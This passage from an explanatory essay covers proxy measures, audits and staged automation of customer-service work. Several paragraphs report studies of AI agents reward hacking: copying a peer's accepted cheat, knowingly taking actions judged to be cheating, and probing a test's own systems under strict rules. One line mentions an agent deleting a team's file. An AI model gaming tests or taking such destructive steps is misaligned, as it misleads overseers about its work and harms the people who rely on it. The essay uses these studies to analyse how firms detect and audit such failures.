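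A firm may take several quarters to push a measure too far, but AI agents can copy a shortcut from each other almost at once. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Such agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Catching the first cheat may therefore not be enough if other agents can still see how it worked.

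Intent is another difference between employees and models. An employee who closes chats early to meet a target generally knows what they are doing, while a model can learn a shortcut because training rewarded it. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, but it also recorded models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

In both cases, other people usually bear the loss first. A firm whose customers leave will eventually lose money, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake. The model has no such stake in the result, and its developer has one only if users notice the bad work and can switch to another model.

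Developers can keep a copy of an earlier model and restore it, whereas Ford took three years to add its 350 specialists. But restoring the old model doesn't undo what the new one did, so the team whose file the agent deleted would still have to replace it.

### Checks outside the target

A firm that relies on a proxy can still arrange to find out early when the proxy stops tracking quality.

A fairly inexpensive way to check a target is to keep a second measure that affects nobody's pay. A firm that pays its chatbot vendor per resolution could also count how many customers come back about the same problem within 30 days. Because nobody's bonus depends on this figure, people may stop collecting it. It also becomes less useful once managers act on it. If they try 20 versions of the bot and keep the one with the fewest repeat contacts, repeat contacts become a target too. Gray Swan keeps its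 test scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, as the SWE-bench problems did.

Some damage takes longer to appear. A firm can check six months later whether the refund arrived and whether the customer stayed. These outcomes are harder to fake than a resolution rate, but by then the firm may have dismissed its staff, and changes in prices or competitors may obscure the cause of the damage.

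Making the randomised test described earlier permanent helps to rule out such other causes. If human agents handled 5% of contacts, at the earlier invented costs of $5 per contact for a person and $1 for a bot, a firm with a million contacts a year would spend an extra $200,000 a year, or 5% of what full automation would save. The test also keeps some staff in practice. But it can mislead if the firm assigns its best agents to the human group, or if those agents work unusually hard because they know their jobs depend on the result.

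### How many cases to review

An expert who reads finished cases can catch problems that don't show up in any count, such as a polite but wrong answer. The firm should choose the cases at random and include those where the customer left without complaining, because reviewing only complaints teaches it only about the customers who complain.

Suppose a bot closes 20,000 cases a month. The firm expects about 5% of its answers to be wrong and wants an estimate that is within two percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. The number of cases it needs is

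$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 457$

where $p$ is the expected error rate and $m$ is the margin. At ten minutes a case, the review takes 76 hours, or about half of one person's month. A firm with two million cases would need almost the same sample, so audits are relatively cheap for large firms.

As with satisfaction scores, the average can hide a high error rate on hard cases. If the bot gets 2.5% of the easy two thirds wrong and 10% of the hard third, its overall error rate is still 5%. Only about 152 cases in the sample would be hard, so the margin of error for them would be nearly five points. Narrowing that to two points would mean reviewing 865 hard cases, which would take 144 hours.

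A random sample is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If one case in 1,000 causes serious harm, there is only a 37% chance that 457 cases include at least one. The firm would need 2,995 cases for a 95% chance. It would do better to read every case of the most dangerous kind, such as those involving large payments.

A larger sample doesn't correct for reviewers who miss mistakes. If they catch only four of every five mistakes, a true error rate of 5% looks like 4%. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Efroni therefore builds known shortcuts into the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. A firm could similarly mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' pile and count how many they find.

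### Being able to go back

Finding a problem isn't much use if the firm can no longer fix it. One precaution is to cut jobs in stages. A firm with 100 agents might cut 20, wait six months, and look at the results before cutting more. If the bot could have replaced everyone, keeping the other 80 for those six months at $45,000 a year each will have cost $1.8 million.

The early results can also mislead because bots usually get the easiest work first. A firm may cut the first 20 jobs without harming customers, but that is little evidence that it can safely cut the last 20. And managers who have already promised the next round of savings have a reason to interpret the results generously.

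The firm also needs people who can take the work back. Ten remaining agents can't do the work of 100, so the firm should decide in advance which contacts they would handle in an emergency. They also need regular practice, for the reason Bainbridge gave. Their wages are the obvious cost, and after a few years without an emergency someone will probably propose saving that money.

Software companies may find this especially hard. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. Few people fully understood large programs before AI either. But engineers who had to take over would first need to learn much of the code, probably by asking an AI to explain it, which would be a problem if the AI was what had failed.

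### A protocol for when not to automate

A firm could also be more careful before it automates. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a formal protocol for this decision. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, though the protocol isn't official bank policy. A role has to pass five gates in order:

1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%.
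2. The firm must not lose too much tacit knowledge.
3. It must still be able to cope when the machine fails.
4. Its exposure to present and future regulation must be manageable.
5. It must not lose too much trust among customers and staff.

Gates two to five each have a risk score from 0 to 1, which must stay below 0.70. If the role fails one of the first three gates, a person keeps it. If it fails the fourth, AI does the work under human supervision, and if it fails the fifth, AI assists a person who decides. A role that passes all five must also have a weighted average risk below 0.60:

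$0.30K + 0.25F + 0.30G + 0.15T$

Here $K$ is the risk to tacit knowledge, $F$ the risk from machine failure, $G$ the regulatory risk and $T$ the risk to trust.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that the weights came from consensus within the lab. The choice of weights can change the decision. A role with scores of 0.50, 0.69, 0.55 and 0.69, in that order, averages 0.59, so the firm may automate it. With equal weights it would average 0.61 and need human supervision. The evidence so far doesn't favour either set of weights.

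The scores that go into the average are a bigger problem. One question is whether the people in a role detect new threats. Answering "yes" lowers the role's risk score for automation by about 0.17, which looks backwards, because a firm that removes such people loses its warning system. A role that fails gate three at 0.82 with a "no" would pass at 0.65 with a "yes". In the paper's examples, the job of coaching managers scores only 0.08 for tacit knowledge, which is hard to believe because the job consists of private conversations about other people.

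The protocol would also have missed Commonwealth Bank's mistake, since none of the questions that affect the score asks whether the workload is growing.

A separate warning appears when machines take over at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, unless regulation requires human involvement in one of the steps. A legally required loan approval could therefore prevent the warning, even if the clerk approved every loan without reading the file.

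The protocol still has advantages. At its gates, a low score on one risk can't cancel out a dangerous score on another. A firm must also write down its reasons before it cuts a job, so someone could later compare its predictions with what happened. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have begun such a study of past decisions but have no results yet, and they haven't tested whether two analysts would give the same role the same scores. Until they have, firms should use the protocol as a list of questions and disregard small differences in its scores.

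A firm that has already decided to cut could also adjust the protocol until the role passes. The paper acknowledges this danger and requires someone to sign every change to the weights and thresholds. Signatures wouldn't stop a manager from rating the need for expert judgement at 2 out of 5 when it should be 4.

### Do more measures mean more to game?

Mike Amundsen, who writes about software, thinks firms should improve bad measures, for example by measuring problem-solving and support as well as speed. The objection is that each new measure gives people and machines something else to game. In the multitask model, rewarding more parts of the work can draw effort away from the parts that are still unmeasured.

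Something similar happens when developers add rules. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 AI models cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. Strict instructions that listed banned behaviour cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own systems, and four models cheated more under the new instructions. The rules were still worth having, because total cheating fell by about three quarters.

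More measures can help even when each of them is poor. Suppose a firm compares many bots on a customer rating, and half of the variation in the ratings is random noise. A bot that scores ten points above average is then expected to be only about five points better, by a formula that Gao and colleagues use. If the firm averages four such ratings with independent errors, a bot with the same ten-point lead is expected to be eight points better. Averaging doesn't help if the ratings share a flaw. For example, if a bot promises a refund that never arrives, four AI judges that read the same transcript will all miss the failure.

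How the firm combines the measures also affects which bots pass. A bot that scores 95 for speed and 55 for accuracy has the same average as one that scores 75 for both. If the firm requires at least 70 on each, only the second passes. FrontierCode similarly gives zero to code that fails an essential requirement, however good the rest is.

The objection is strongest when every measure affects someone's pay or a vendor's fee. An audit reduces this problem if its reviewers work outside the department that bought the bot and nobody knows in advance which cases they will read. Some of the problem remains, because a manager who could lose the bot over a bad audit will want a say in what counts as an error. The firm should settle that definition before the first case comes in.
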